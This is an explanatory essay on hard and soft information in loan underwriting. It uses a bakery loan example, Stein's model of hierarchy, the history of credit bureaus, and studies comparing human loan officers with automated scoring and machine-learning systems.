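# What is lost when judgment is delegated to systems that see only codified information

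## Hard and soft information in a loan decision

Underwriting, the decision whether to lend, how much and on what terms, rests on information about the borrower, which economists who study banks divide into hard and soft. Hard information, such as last year's sales or a history of on-time payments, can be recorded, usually as numbers, and means the same to anyone who receives it. Soft information, such as a loan officer's impression that an owner is trustworthy, takes its meaning partly from its context and from the person who gathered it, so some of it is lost when it is recorded. In *Information*, a survey of this research, Liberti and Petersen (2018) trace the distinction to attempts to understand how lending was changing. Banks had once been local, and their officers knew the borrowers, but more numerical data and automated credit decisions turned much of lending into a national and sometimes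 impersonal business. The question of what such a change loses and gains arises in any field where people hand a judgment to a system that has only the record.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the owner of a four-year-old bakery asks her bank for $60,000 to buy a second oven. Her application lists her annual sales, debts, business account balance and record of paying bills. Sales fell 12% last year.

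Suppose the bank sends a loan officer, who spends two hours at the bakery. The owner tells him that the city dug up her street from March to June, and that a café chain wants more bread than her one oven can bake. He notices that she knows the cost of each loaf to the cent but turns vague when he asks about her business partner, who left in the autumn. He has lent to other bakeries in town and remembers which got into trouble, and why.

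Now suppose the bank uses a scoring system. In the simplest version, the system multiplies each number on the application by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The scoring system approves the loan if S is above a cutoff. The 12% fall in sales lowers S by the same amount whether the cause was roadworks or bad bread. S leaves out both the café chain and the vagueness about the partner, and the second omission helps her. But the system treats her numbers the same way as everyone else's, costs almost nothing to run again, and is unaffected by how charming she is. Both procedures end in a yes or a no, as Liberti and Petersen point out, and the scoring system reaches its answer with less information.

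### What makes information hard

Liberti and Petersen give three characteristics that separate hard from soft information, the most obvious being form. Hard information almost always comes as numbers, while soft information often comes as text: opinions, rumors, a manager's plans, commentary on the market. This is probably the weakest of their tests, and they concede that a computer can turn any text into numbers. How much of value is lost in the conversion matters more. Codified information is a useful separate term for whatever someone has put into a form that a system can store and process, including text. If the officer types up two pages about his visit, those pages are codified, but most of what is in them is still soft. A scoring formula could not use them, while a language model can read them but may not be able to use what they contain.

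Independence from context is more fundamental to hard information than numerical form. The meaning of a hard fact depends only on what the sender transmits, so the receiver knows everything relevant that the sender knew. Liberti and Petersen give the example of an index of borrowers' honesty. Anyone can create a numerical index, but its scores are hard information only if "your interpretation of a 3" is the same as mine.

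Two officers at the baker's bank might both rate applicants' honesty from 1 to 5. One gives a 3 to every applicant he has no reason to doubt. The other gives a 3 only when she has caught an applicant being less than fully truthful. Both officers' scores go into one database column, next to the account balances, and look just as reliable as the balances do. Someone at headquarters can't interpret a 3 without knowing which officer gave it and what that officer is like. The bank could fix this with a rule that a 3 means no missed payments in two years and a tax return that matches the stated income. Everyone would then read a 3 the same way, but the score would measure punctuality and consistent paperwork rather than honesty.

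Hard and soft information also differ in how easily one person can collect the information and another decide on it. With hard information this is easy, because the bank knows in advance which facts it wants, what values they can take and how it will use them. An applicant can fill in a form on her phone without help. With soft information, the same person often collects it and makes the decision, partly because the collector may not know what he is looking for. The officer did not go to the bakery to ask about a departed partner. He may understand why the owner's vague answer mattered only months later, when another owner turns vague in the same way. Until then, it would be hard for him to record the answer in a way that anticipates that use.

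Information ranges from hard to soft, and Liberti and Petersen say there is no sharp line between the two. The baker's bank balance is near the hard end. Her sales figure is a little softer if she keeps her own books and takes a lot of cash. Her forecast of sales with a second oven is also a number, but it is only as good as the assumptions behind it, and Liberti and Petersen class projections as soft. Her trustworthiness is at the soft end.

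### Four neighboring ideas

Several other terms overlap with soft information, and writers often use them as if they were the same.

Tacit knowledge is what a person knows and acts on but cannot fully state. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) starts with skills such as riding a bicycle, which someone can do with no idea, or a wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. He extends the point to recognition. People read a mood in a face without being able to say which signs they used, and medical students who have memorized the symptoms of a disease still have to learn to recognize it at the bedside. Attempts to write such knowledge down tend to capture only part of it. The British police of his day had a file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but they still used the likeness as one clue among others.

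The officer's sense that the baker is hiding something is probably both tacit and soft, but knowledge can be one without the other. The ability to balance on a bicycle is tacit but has none of the other properties on this list. It is the same in every town, millions of people have it, and it involves no message that a receiver could misunderstand. Suppose, on the other hand, that a newspaper critic calls the bakery "ambitious". Her opinion is neither tacit nor secret, because she has stated and published it, and it does not report a passing local circumstance. It is still soft, because how informative "ambitious" is depends on who wrote it and what she usually means by it.

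Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an essay against central economic planning, discusses knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine stands partly idle, that a surplus stock exists, or that a steamer is about to sail half-empty. He held that such knowledge by its nature cannot enter into statistics, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. The planner must therefore leave some decisions to the "man on the spot". Stein (2015), in *Incomplete Contracts and the Role of Small Firms*, takes this passage as his definition of soft information when he explains which organizations can use it.

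The local knowledge Hayek described can also be hard information. Suppose a bakery in the next town is closing on Friday, and a sign in its window offers a used oven for $9,000. This is local knowledge, and it could change how much the baker needs to borrow. It is also hard, because everyone who passes the sign reads the same thing and a photograph would prove it. A national average of oven prices would miss it, but a website that listed every used oven separately would not. Hayek's argument applies to aggregation and delay. Better records can fix some of those problems, but they do much less for the honesty score.

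Private information is whatever one side of a deal knows and the other does not. The baker may owe her brother $15,000 under a signed note that she left off the application. That debt is private, but it is also hard information, because it is a number on paper that would mean the same to anyone who saw it and a court could enforce it. Liberti and Petersen likewise describe what banks learned about their borrowers over the years as private information that could be hard or soft.

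Economists who study contracts distinguish what the parties can observe from what they can verify, meaning establish before a third party such as a judge. Liberti and Petersen hold that a fact is verifiable only if both parties and any outsider who might have to enforce the contract interpret it the same way. They therefore treat soft information as unverifiable. A lender can produce records showing that a borrower paid her bills, and can never fully document that she is honest. But a fact can be unverifiable without being soft. Suppose the officer promised the baker by phone that the bank would lend another $20,000 if monthly sales passed $30,000. Both remember the figures and agree on what they meant, but nobody recorded the call, so if the bank denies the promise, she has nothing to show a judge. The critic's "ambitious" is different because the baker may read it as praise and the officer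 as a warning, so they never shared an observation.

### How credit bureaus hardened local opinion

Hardening means turning soft information into a score, category or record that others can use. The standard historical example is the American credit bureau. Before the bureaus, most trade was local, and merchants gave credit to people they had dealt with for years. Better transport and communication then brought orders from strangers. A New York wholesaler might ship goods on 90 days' credit to a distant storekeeper he knew nothing about.

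Lewis Tappan, a textile merchant who had himself failed in the panic of 1837, founded the Mercantile Agency in New York in 1841 to sell what neighbors knew about a storekeeper. His early advertisement, as Bunk's *Rate the Room* recounts, invited doubters to bring a list of the bad debts they had made since the agency opened and check, for free, how those debtors had stood on its books at the time of sale. The agency, which later became R.G. Dun & Company and eventually Dun & Bradstreet, had 679 local informants within five years and 2,000 by 1851, when it received an average of 600 new or updated reports and 400 enquiries a day, according to Kurunmäki and Miller's *Calculating failure* (2013).

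The informants sent in their reports as prose. An 1848 entry about a tailor who had absconded reads "Failed & now in Boston". Harvard Library's *R.G. Dun & Company Credit Reports* describes the surviving reports, which fill 2,522 handwritten volumes. They cover how long a business had existed, what it was worth and where the money came from, with occasional remarks on the owners' reputation. This information was codified but still soft. It was also hard to transmit. A subscriber had to send someone to the agency's office, where a clerk read the report aloud. Lipartito (2011), in *The Narrative and the Algorithm*, attributes this practice partly to libel law, which protected the agency only while it confined its reports to creditors with an interest in them.

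John Bradstreet introduced a book of coded credit ratings in 1857, and Dun, a competitor, followed with the Reference Book in 1859. Dun condensed each firm into two ratings, one for pecuniary strength, roughly net worth, and one for general credit, meaning the ability and willingness to repay. According to the Library of Congress's *New to the Digital Collections* (2022), entries in the volumes from 1900 to 1924 gave a firm's name, industry, financial strength and credit rating, but no owner's name or street address.

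Distant merchants gained a great deal because they could decide about a customer they had never met, relying on an informant who was also a stranger, without sending anyone to check. Liberti and Petersen say the ratings extended the geographic reach of trade credit, and small-town storekeepers presumably gained suppliers who would otherwise have had no reason to trust them.

The ratings left out the reasons behind each grade and how sure the informant was. In 1854 a correspondent in Ohio wrote, "I think he will fail before long if he has not already", and a letter grade cannot record the doubt in "I think". Liberti and Petersen cite work by the sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Barry Cohen, who found that the detailed reports in the bureaus' offices predicted business failures better than the published ratings did. However, this comparison does not isolate the value of information that could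 not be codified, because the bureaus also had a commercial reason to leave detail out of the ratings. They charged extra for the detailed reports, and one subscriber could easily pass a rating on to another.

Liberti and Petersen call the bureaus' standardized reports a very early form of hard information, but Lipartito is more skeptical about how hard the ratings were. Most of the firms that Dun rated kept rudimentary books or none, so even net worth was an agent's estimate. Dun thought it impossible to give a small retailer an A for credit when A was also the top grade for a giant like the Chicago merchant Marshall Field, but a lower grade misstated the retailer's willingness to pay. Lipartito finds little evidence that the ratings predicted failure, or even that two agencies would have rated the same firm alike, which is the same problem as the two officers' 3s, but on a national scale.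 Dun also redesigned its rating system in 1864, according to the Library of Congress' *Early Volumes Added to Dun & Bradstreet Reference Book Digital Collection* (2023), so a reader needs the key for the right year to interpret a rating. The company itself warned clients against using the ratings as a simple score, and treated them as a starting point for reading the written reports.

Both accounts can be right if hardness is a matter of degree. The ratings circulated like hard information, but their meaning still depended on who had assigned them. A merchant in New York could not tell from the page how much judgment had gone into a letter rating.

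Any loan decision also hardens information, since it reduces hours of conversation to one word. Liberti and Petersen argue that this loses nothing important if the decision is the last step, but it does lose something if later decisions rely on that word. If the next lender or scoring system receives only the fact that the baker's bank once said yes, it has no record of the roadworks, the café chain or the officer's doubt about the partner.

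### Whose goals the decision serves

The officer in the example is lending the bank's money, not his own, and may not always act in the bank's interest. The bank is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf someone decides. The officer is its agent, but if a scoring system makes the decision, the system is the agent instead. An officer with discretion, meaning freedom to depart from a rule or a machine's recommendation, can use what he learned at the bakery, but he can also approve a loan to a friend. According to Liberti and Petersen, the bank has to weigh the value of his soft information against the gap between his incentives and its own, and one attraction of hard information is that the bank can use it to take the decision away from him.

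A scoring system has no friends to favor, but someone still has to give it an objective. The bank's intended objective is everything it wants from the decision, including what nobody wrote down. It may want the $60,000 back with interest, a customer who stays for twenty years, and no part in ruining a family business. Its measured objective is the recorded quantity that it builds, trains or pays its agent to improve, whether that agent is a person or a system. For the system, that might be the share of loans that fall 90 days behind within two years. For an officer whose bonus depends on how many loans he makes, it is the number of loans.

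With these terms in place, three questions about the baker's loan come apart.

First, the decision loses information. The system has no record of the roadworks, so its estimate of her chance of repaying may be wrong. More data could, in principle, fix this.

Delegating a loan decision to such a system can also lose some of the bank's goals, and more information about the borrower would not restore them. A system that had every fact the loan officer had and predicted late payment perfectly would still turn away a borrower who will fall behind once, catch up and bank there for twenty years, because its target does not include the value of those twenty years.

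The last is how people behave once they know what counts. Suppose the baker hears that the system checks her account balance on the last day of the month and borrows $10,000 from her brother for the weekend. The balance is still accurate and still hard, but it no longer indicates what it did for earlier borrowers, who had no reason to arrange theirs. Nineteenth-century merchants had a similar interest in their files. Dun barred them from receiving reports about themselves, but *Allow Me to Suggest that your Inquiry Is a Funk*, a paper on the company's early reports, describes how merchants found ways to obtain them almost from the beginning.

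## Why soft information is lost when the decision moves away from the person who gathered it

The loan officer could have spent his two hours at the bakery on something else, so the value of the visit depended on whether anyone would act on what he learned. Stein (2000, final version 2002), in *Information Production and Capital Allocation*, put this at the center of a model of how firms should be organized. He wanted to explain why large banks that buy small ones then lend less to small businesses. The loans they dropped often seemed to be good ones, since other local banks often picked them up and a borrower's credit quality did not predict whether the merged bank would drop it.

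### When a visit is worth making

Suppose a visit takes time and effort that the officer values at 1. He gets a bonus or satisfaction worth 3 to him if someone acts on what he finds, and nothing otherwise. If p is the chance that someone acts on it, his expected net gain is 3p − 1, so the visit is worth making only if p is above one third. These numbers and the values of p below are invented.

| Who decides on the loan | p | Officer's expected gain |
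|---|---|---|
| The officer himself | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| A manager in his branch | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A manager in another city who has known him for years | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A stranger in another city | 0.2 | −0.4 |

The officer visits the bakery in the first three cases but stays at his desk in the last, so the stranger, who would have used one finding in five, gets none. His choice is sensible, but it can be bad for the bank. If a finding that someone uses is worth 10 to the bank, a visit is worth 2 on average even with the stranger in charge, which is twice what the visit costs.

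Now suppose the officer can spend another 0.5 on getting documents, and the stranger acts on documents 80% of the time. The officer expects to gain 3 × 0.8 − 1.5 = 0.9, so he goes after all. But he comes back with a signed order from the café chain, and he has no reason to ask about the partner who left.

### How Stein derives the loss

The example takes p as given. Stein's model explains why p falls when a head office takes over the decision, and why the officer can't fix this by sending a report.

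The model has two offices, called Little Rock and Tulsa after Stein's illustration. Each has two projects, and each project is equally likely to be good or bad. There are four units of money to lend, and a project can take none, one or two. In Stein's sample figures, a bad project earns 0.05 on one unit, while a good one earns 0.10 on one unit and 0.19 on two. An office with one good and one bad project should therefore put both its units into the good one and earn 0.19, rather than split them and earn 0.15. The officer has to do research to find out whether each project is good or bad, and the research may fail.

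Officers in the model want to lend well, but they also want as much money to lend as they can get. An officer will therefore always say that both of his projects are good. His information is soft, meaning he can't prove it to anyone else, so head office has no reason to believe him.

If each office is an independent bank with two units of its own, research is useful in the half of cases where the office has one good and one bad project. Write g(n) and b(n) for what a good or bad project earns on n units. The average value of knowing is then

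V = ½ [g(2) − g(1) − b(1)]

which is 0.02 with Stein's figures.

Now put both offices under one chief executive. With probability q, she learns whether either office has two good projects, but she can't tell an office with one good project from an office with none. If only Tulsa has two, she sends all four units there. An officer in Little Rock who has worked out which of his two projects is the good one then has no money to put into it. Tulsa has two good projects a quarter of the time, so the value of his research falls to

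V × (1 − q/4)

Given what she knows, the chief executive is right to choose Tulsa. The damage happens earlier, when the Little Rock officer sees that his work may be wasted and does less of it.

With these two offices, the value of research falls by at most a quarter, from 0.02 to 0.015. How much research the bank loses depends on how strongly officers respond to that fall, which the model does not specify. Two independent banks do better if officers respond strongly. The combined bank can move money to where the good projects are, so it does better if officers hardly respond. The theory therefore does not imply that decisions should always stay with the person who gathered the information.

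### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. A boss who knows nothing about the loans has only formal authority. Her best option is to approve what her loan officer proposes, so he makes the decisions in practice and still has a reason to visit bakeries. Aghion and Tirole suggested keeping a boss overloaded so that she has little time to investigate proposals and overrule her subordinates.

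Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates generally lose motivation when they lack full authority. Stein disagrees. In his model, lacking authority reduces subordinates' motivation when their information is soft, but increases it when they can turn what they find into hard information that their superiors can verify.

Suppose an officer who has done successful research can prove his findings to the chief executive with probability z. If he has at least one good project, he shows her the evidence and gets, or protects, a share of the money. If both projects are bad, he keeps quiet, and she can't tell whether he is hiding something or found nothing, so research can only help him. Stein shows that its value to the officer is more than V + z/4. With the sample figures and z close to 1, that is over 0.25, compared with 0.02 for an officer who runs his own bank. Taking the decision away from him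 makes him work harder, because he has to persuade her to give him the money. This is why Stein expects large banks to do well at mortgages, where tax returns supply most of the evidence, and badly at small-business loans.

But the officer is now working to persuade, and he can put too much effort into it. In a further version of the model, officers choose between soft research and a less productive kind that yields documents. They may choose the second kind even when the bank would be better off with the first, because the money one office wins with a good report comes out of the other's budget. Stein compares this to a department chair who has already decided to offer someone tenure and collects outside letters to convince a dean, though the chair may learn nothing new from them.

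### Distance inside one bank

*Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use* (Liberti and Mian, 2008) tests this most directly, using the 1998 credit files of all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina. For each client, a loan officer collected audited financial figures and graded 18 softer matters, such as how professional the management was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Final approval came from one of five levels, the lowest being the officer himself. The bank's manual set the level before the officer began his research, based on facts such as the loan's size and the client's industry and credit score, so he knew who would decide and couldn't change it.

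At the upper three levels, credit limits followed the officers' grades much less closely and the audited figures much more closely. Approval at an upper level rather than a lower one raised the credit limit by about 0.8% for a firm whose audited score was higher by 1% of a standard deviation, and lowered it by about 0.7% for a firm whose subjective score was higher by the same amount. The pattern held when Liberti and Mian compared only clients of the same officer, and when they controlled for the facts that determined the approval level.

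The weights were similar at levels 1 and 2, then shifted abruptly at level 3. Managers at level 2 always worked in the officer's own branch, and those at levels 4 and 5 never did. At level 3, 17 of the 54 clients had an approver in the branch and 37 had one elsewhere. Approvers elsewhere relied much less on the grades. The sample is small, but it suggests that being in another building matters more than being higher in rank. The drop in reliance was also much smaller when the officer had been at the bank for seven years or more, presumably because managers who had dealt with an officer for years knew what he meant by a 3.

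The grades in these files were already codified, so the study can't measure what officers knew but never wrote down. It also can't settle whether distant managers distrusted good grades or officers took less care over grades they sent to distant managers. Liberti and Mian slightly favor communication difficulties as the explanation. To explain the results by incentives, they would have to assume that officers still feel part of the decision when the boss sits nearby, which seems fairly plausible. They found no systematic difference in later defaults or profits between clients approved at high and low levels. Argentina's 2001 economic crisis makes those outcomes hard to interpret, but the study does not show that relying on harder information cost this bank anything.

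In *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production*, Skrastins and Vig studied a reorganization of roughly 2,000 bank branches in India. They found that branches that became more hierarchical rationed credit, standardized their loan contracts and made loans that performed worse. Hierarchy did better where corruption was high, which fits the worry that loan officers can use their discretion for personal gain.

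### Large banks and small ones

If Stein is right, large banks should also deal with small firms differently than small banks do. *Does function follow organizational form?* (Berger, Miller and colleagues, including Stein, 2005) tested this on 1,131 American firms with fewer than 500 employees, using loans made between 1990 and 1994. Firms that appeared to keep financial records borrowed from banks about 24% larger than similar firms without them, as one would expect if small banks have an advantage in lending to firms that are hard to assess from documents.

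That result also creates a problem, because firms choose their banks. An owner with tidy spreadsheets may prefer a large bank and also need fewer visits, in which case the size of the bank explains nothing. Berger and colleagues therefore used the typical size of banks in each firm's area, and the state's past rules on opening branches, to isolate the effect of ending up with a large bank because there was little else nearby. They then compared a bank with $163 million in assets with one that had $7.69 billion, the 25th and 75th percentiles of their sample. For a firm with the larger bank:

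- the predicted distance to the branch was 114% greater;
- the chance of dealing with the bank mainly by phone or mail was 38%, up from 15%;
- the relationship had lasted 4.5 years, down from 8.8;
- the chance that the bank was its only lender was 27%, down from 74%.

Firms that had to use large banks also paid more of their suppliers' bills late. Paying late is an expensive way to borrow, which suggests that these firms couldn't get enough credit from their banks.

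Stein's model predicts all of this, but another explanation predicts most of it too. Officers and directors in one sample of small Texas banks owned nearly 70% of the stock on average. An owner has good reason to visit a bakery because he bears the loss if the loan goes bad. In the made-up example, a small bank raises p under Stein's theory and the 3 under the ownership theory. Berger and colleagues had no data on ownership and regard the two theories as complementary.

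### Making officers answer for their ratings

Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied a large state-owned Chinese bank that reorganized its lending after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001. The bank's loan officers rated each borrower from 1 (riskiest) to 8 (safest). Before the reform, a group produced the rating and no individual was accountable for it. Afterwards, one officer signed it, and the bank could hold that officer liable for bad loans made on an inaccurate rating. A committee chaired by the branch president still made the final decision on loans.

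The officer will do research at a lower p when a good finding is worth more to him. If it is worth 6 in the example instead of 3, a visit that costs 1 makes sense whenever p is above one sixth, so he would go even with the stranger in charge.

The old ratings barely predicted repayment. Among 3,665 loans made before the reform, borrowers rated 3 repaid in full and on time in 57.7% of cases, and borrowers rated 8 did so in 61.7%. Those rated 4 to 7 did worse than those rated 3. Other things being equal, a firm that had defaulted in the previous year tended to get a slightly better rating. Among 33,996 loans made after the reform, on-time repayment rose with each step up in rating, from 72.8% for a 3 to 100% for an 8.

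The bank probably learned more about its borrowers, rather than just recording in the ratings what its bankers already knew. Qian and colleagues checked this by looking at interest rates, which should reflect whatever the bank knew, written down or not. The rates also became better at predicting default.

It is less clear how much of this information was soft. The ratings combined accounting figures with impressions from interviews, and they also began to track the accounting figures more closely. Basic facts about the firm, such as its size, debt and profits, explained about 8% of the variation in ratings before the reform and 23% after it. Some officers may simply have started paying attention to the accounts. The economy was also booming, and the rules changed at every branch, so there was no unreformed group for comparison.

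Ratings also predicted repayment better when the officer and the branch president had worked together longer. The bank did not assign these pairs at random, but the pattern held after controlling for each person's experience and the officer's record. This result fits what Liberti and Mian found about long-serving officers in Argentina.

### Unused information and information nobody gathers

When a bank moves its decisions to a scoring system, soft information may still exist but go unused, or people may stop gathering it. The difference affects how the bank can detect and repair the loss.

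Suppose the bank adopts a scoring system but still sends officers out to check on existing borrowers. The officer still hears the vague answer about the partner, but the score leaves it out. The bank can compare his notes and the scores with later defaults to work out what the notes would have added. If that is a lot, the bank can let him object to a decision.

Suppose instead that the officer stops going, because nothing he learns can change the outcome. The same comparison will now show that officers add nothing to the score. That will be true of the officers the bank has by then, but it will be weak evidence of what they added before the system arrived. Giving them back their authority may not help for a while, because the officer learned what a vague answer meant by lending to bakeries that failed, and he would have to build up that experience again.

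The Chinese study is the best evidence here that incentives affect how much information people produce, because the ratings became more accurate as well as more influential. The Argentine results are compatible with either kind of loss. Not all soft information depends on incentives. An officer who buys his bread at the bakery every morning learns something about it without extra effort, and will keep learning whoever makes the decision. Stein's argument applies to knowledge that takes deliberate effort to gather, and it extends to securitization, where a lender sells its loans to investors who see only the recorded figures.

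### Is an automated decider a more distant boss?

A scoring system that has no input for a finding is like a boss so remote that p is zero. The theory therefore predicts that officers will stop making visits whose only purpose is to inform the decision. The comparison holds here but fails in several other respects.

In Stein's model, the Little Rock officer's work is wasted because a chief executive finds a better use for the money in Tulsa. A scoring system with a fixed cutoff doesn't move money between cities. There, the officer's work is wasted simply because he has nowhere to enter what he found, and the bank can change that. Filomeni, Udell and Zazzaro (2016) describe banks where loan officers turn their own assessments of a firm's management, strategy or reputation into an input to its credit score. The bank could also let officers overrule the system in some cases, which would raise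 p again.

A human boss is also busy. She may have formal authority over thousands of loans but look closely at only fifty, which leaves her officers with real authority over the rest. A scoring system evaluates every application at almost no cost, so an officer has no discretion unless the bank deliberately leaves him some. In this respect, automation probably discourages research more than distance does.

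A manager in another city can learn over the years how a particular loan officer grades borrowers, which a system that receives only financial ratios cannot do. But a system that received every officer's grades, along with the officer's name and the later repayments, could estimate what a 3 from each officer implies about repayment, perhaps sooner than a manager who sees a few of that officer's files a year.

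The last difference concerns hard information, where Stein's theory is most favorable to central control. His officers work harder because the chief executive will look at any proof they bring, even a kind she has never seen. A scoring system takes only the inputs its designers chose, so the café chain's signed order has no effect on the score unless there is a field for it. Officers then have less reason to look for new evidence and more reason to concentrate on the fields that are scored. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl studied a lender that lent on hard information alone and rewarded its officers for volume. The officers increasingly scored applications several times to get them over the cutoff. Loans that had been scored more times were more likely to default, which suggests that the officers were not just correcting typing errors.

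## Whether automated underwriting predicts worse without soft information

A scoring system has less information about the baker than an officer who has visited her, but its prediction of whether she will repay is worse only if the officer uses what he knows reasonably well. In several studies comparing human underwriters with automated ones, the automated ones seem to do at least as well in normal times.

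### A randomized trial in car loans

In 2013 one of the ten largest auto lenders in the United States launched an automated underwriting system and kept its human underwriters working alongside it. The lender randomly assigned each application to the system or a person with equal probability, so the two groups of applicants were alike on average. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) used this to compare the system with the human underwriters. According to their 2021 presentation of the results, the trial covered about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships, which led to 140,000 loans.

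The human underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%. The system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points (10.2%) more and were 1.6 points (6.8%) less likely to default. The system also charged about 0.44 points more interest, which accounts for some of the extra profit. But higher interest can't easily explain the lower default rate, because larger monthly payments make a loan harder to repay.

Jansen and colleagues found that the system's profit advantage over people was largest on difficult cases, where gaps in the file call for judgment and people might be expected to do best. The advantage was 1.9 points among the quarter of borrowers with the highest credit scores and 4.1 points among the quarter with the lowest. It was 1.3 points for borrowers with the least debt relative to income and 3.6 points for those with the most. It was also larger for loans whose outcomes were harder to forecast.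 People did about as well as the system on simple, low-risk loans, but their results worsened as the loans got riskier and more complex.

Part of the gap probably had little to do with information. The human underwriters seem to have used their discretion to win business, like the officers in Berg and colleagues' study who scored applications repeatedly until they passed. Lending a high-risk borrower more than 125% of the car's value required an exception and a higher rate. Just below that limit, underwriters could offer a risky borrower a competitive price, which matters when lenders bid against each other for a dealer's loans. They were especially likely to approve loans there. Those borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt and more past bankruptcies, and the underwriters charged them less than the system did. After three years, the system's loans just below the limit had a default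 rate 8 points lower than the human ones. Its profit advantage there was 7.5 points, compared with 2.3 points for loans slightly further from the limit.

The trial is less informative about the baker's officer, because its underwriters had a very different job. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes how American car loans usually work. The dealer sends the application electronically to several lenders, where an underwriter may review the credit report, the car's details and the proposed terms. The underwriter may call the dealer if something doesn't match, but nobody visits the borrower. Most of the soft information was therefore probably missing before the trial began. The result is strong evidence that a lender can gain by replacing a distant underwriter with a system, but much weaker evidence about replacing someone who knows the borrower.

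### Splitting a loan officer's decision in two

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2020) tried to measure the soft information itself. He studied more than 30,000 loans that a Chinese lender made to small businesses between 2011 and 2015. Field employees visited each business to collect accounts and bank statements and take a few photographs. The lender then assigned each case at random to a loan officer at headquarters, who read the file, looked at the photographs and could phone the borrower. Every borrower paid about the same interest rate, so once an officer approved a loan, the main decision left was its size.

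Liu had every piece of hard information that the officers had. He wrote each decision as

loan size = H(X) + s

Here X is the hard information, H(X) is the loan that the officer would usually make on a file like this one, and s is the actual loan minus H(X). To estimate H, he trained a separate model on each of 28 officers' past decisions. Suppose an officer usually lends 50,000 yuan to shop owners with similar files. If she phones one of them, likes what she hears and lends 60,000, then s is 10,000.

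The officer's mood that day would also affect s, so Liu checked whether s predicts repayment, which mood alone should not do. A loan at the 75th percentile of s had a profit rate 1.5% higher (apparently meaning percentage points) than one at the 25th. Officers whose s varied more from loan to loan also had fewer defaults and higher profits. So the officers do seem to have learned something useful from the phone calls and photographs. The method probably understates how much they learned. If an officer always calls about a sudden jump in cash flow, and the calls usually lead her to lend less, the model will attribute the reduction to the jump rather than to the call.

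To judge how well officers used the hard information, Liu trained another model to predict repayment from it. For each month, he reassigned the sizes of the loans that officers had made, giving the largest to the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk.

Suppose the lender has 150,000 yuan for three borrowers. The first will repay 125% of his loan, the second 120% and the third 60%. The officers lend them 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000, and the lender gets back 139,500, a loss of 7%. A model that ranked them correctly would lend them 70,000, 50,000 and 30,000, and the lender would get back 165,500, a profit of about 10%.

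Liu's results on loans that he had kept out of the training data were:

| Who or what ranked the borrowers | Information used | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Hard and soft | 15.6% |
| Linear formula | Hard only | 13.5% |
| Boosted decision trees | Hard only | 21.5% |

The linear formula, which works like the simple scoring system in the baker's example, did worse than the officers. Boosted decision trees combine many small sequences of yes-or-no questions, so they can pick up cases where one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, a college degree might matter a lot in one industry and hardly at all in another. Using the same files as the linear formula and no soft information, the trees beat the officers by 5.9 points. At this lender, the officers' soft information helped, but not enough to make up for how poorly they read the files.

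Liu found that 147 of the 205 coded facts in a file helped the trees predict repayment, while individual officers relied on between 25 and 56. Officers also overreacted to extremely bad accounting numbers, and were 28% more likely to misrank a borrower who had at least one. But they also responded to such numbers by spending 13% more time on the borrower, and the soft-information part of their decisions, s, varied 40% more for these borrowers and predicted repayment better.

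The 21.5% comes from a simulation in which the model changed only the sizes of loans to people the officers had already approved. The simulation assumes that the effects of making some loans larger and others smaller roughly cancel out. Liu did check that the model's success didn't depend on data from later loans. When trained each month only on earlier loans, the model overtook the officers in the sixth month.

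Someone also had to visit every business to collect the figures the model used, so this lender would still have needed its field employees if it had automated the officers' decisions. Liu's results are evidence about who should evaluate the file, but they don't show that a lender can do without the people who compile it.

### Adding invoices and text

A bank can also respond to missing soft information by collecting more hard information. Suppose the baker's bank could see every invoice she sent or received. It would see her flour purchases drop in March and recover in July, and the café chain order more often. An officer could then learn that her bad year was mostly over without visiting her.

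*The Transformative Role of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Banking* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines about 4.5 million loans to businesses from a large state-owned Chinese bank between 2015 and 2023. In July 2019 the bank replaced its staff's credit ratings with logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, using data it already had. In October 2020 it added tax invoices between firms, transaction records and text from scanned documents, and switched to neural networks.

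Chen and colleagues compared small and medium-sized firms with large ones:

effect = (change for smaller firms) − (change for large firms)

The comparison assumes that the economy affected both groups, while the new technology should mainly help smaller firms, about which the bank had known less. By this measure, the share of smaller firms' loans with no credit rating fell by 2.4 percentage points, and their default rate fell by 2.7 points from 9.12%. The raw default rate fell much further, to 2.14%, but the number of smaller borrowers also more than doubled, whereas the 2.7-point estimate is based on the same firms over time.

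Most of the improvement came with the new data, as these changes relative to large firms show:

| | Machine learning on existing data (July 2019) | Further change with new data and models (October 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Loans with no rating | −1.6 points | −2.0 points |
| Defaults | −1.5 points (not statistically significant) | −2.8 points |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the data mattered more than the algorithm, though they acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two because the bank changed both in October 2020. This limitation matters more than they suggest, because in Liu's simulation, switching from a linear formula to decision trees raised profit by 8 points with no new data.

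The comparison with large firms is a bigger problem. Smaller firms can improve relative to large ones because they default less or because large firms default more. Chen and colleagues also split the sample by whether the bank had a firm's financial records, and their coefficients make it possible to work out which happened. Relative to large firms with records:

- defaults rose by 5.4 points among large firms without records;
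- defaults rose by 0.8 points among smaller firms without records;
- defaults rose by 1.0 point among smaller firms with records.

Smaller firms without records therefore appear to have done much better only in comparison with large firms without records, which did badly. Splitting the sample by state ownership gives similar results. Defaults at large private firms rose by 8.1 points relative to large state-owned firms, and those at smaller private firms rose by 1.2 points. The bank used its new technology on the large private firms too, so better data didn't prevent the rise in defaults there.

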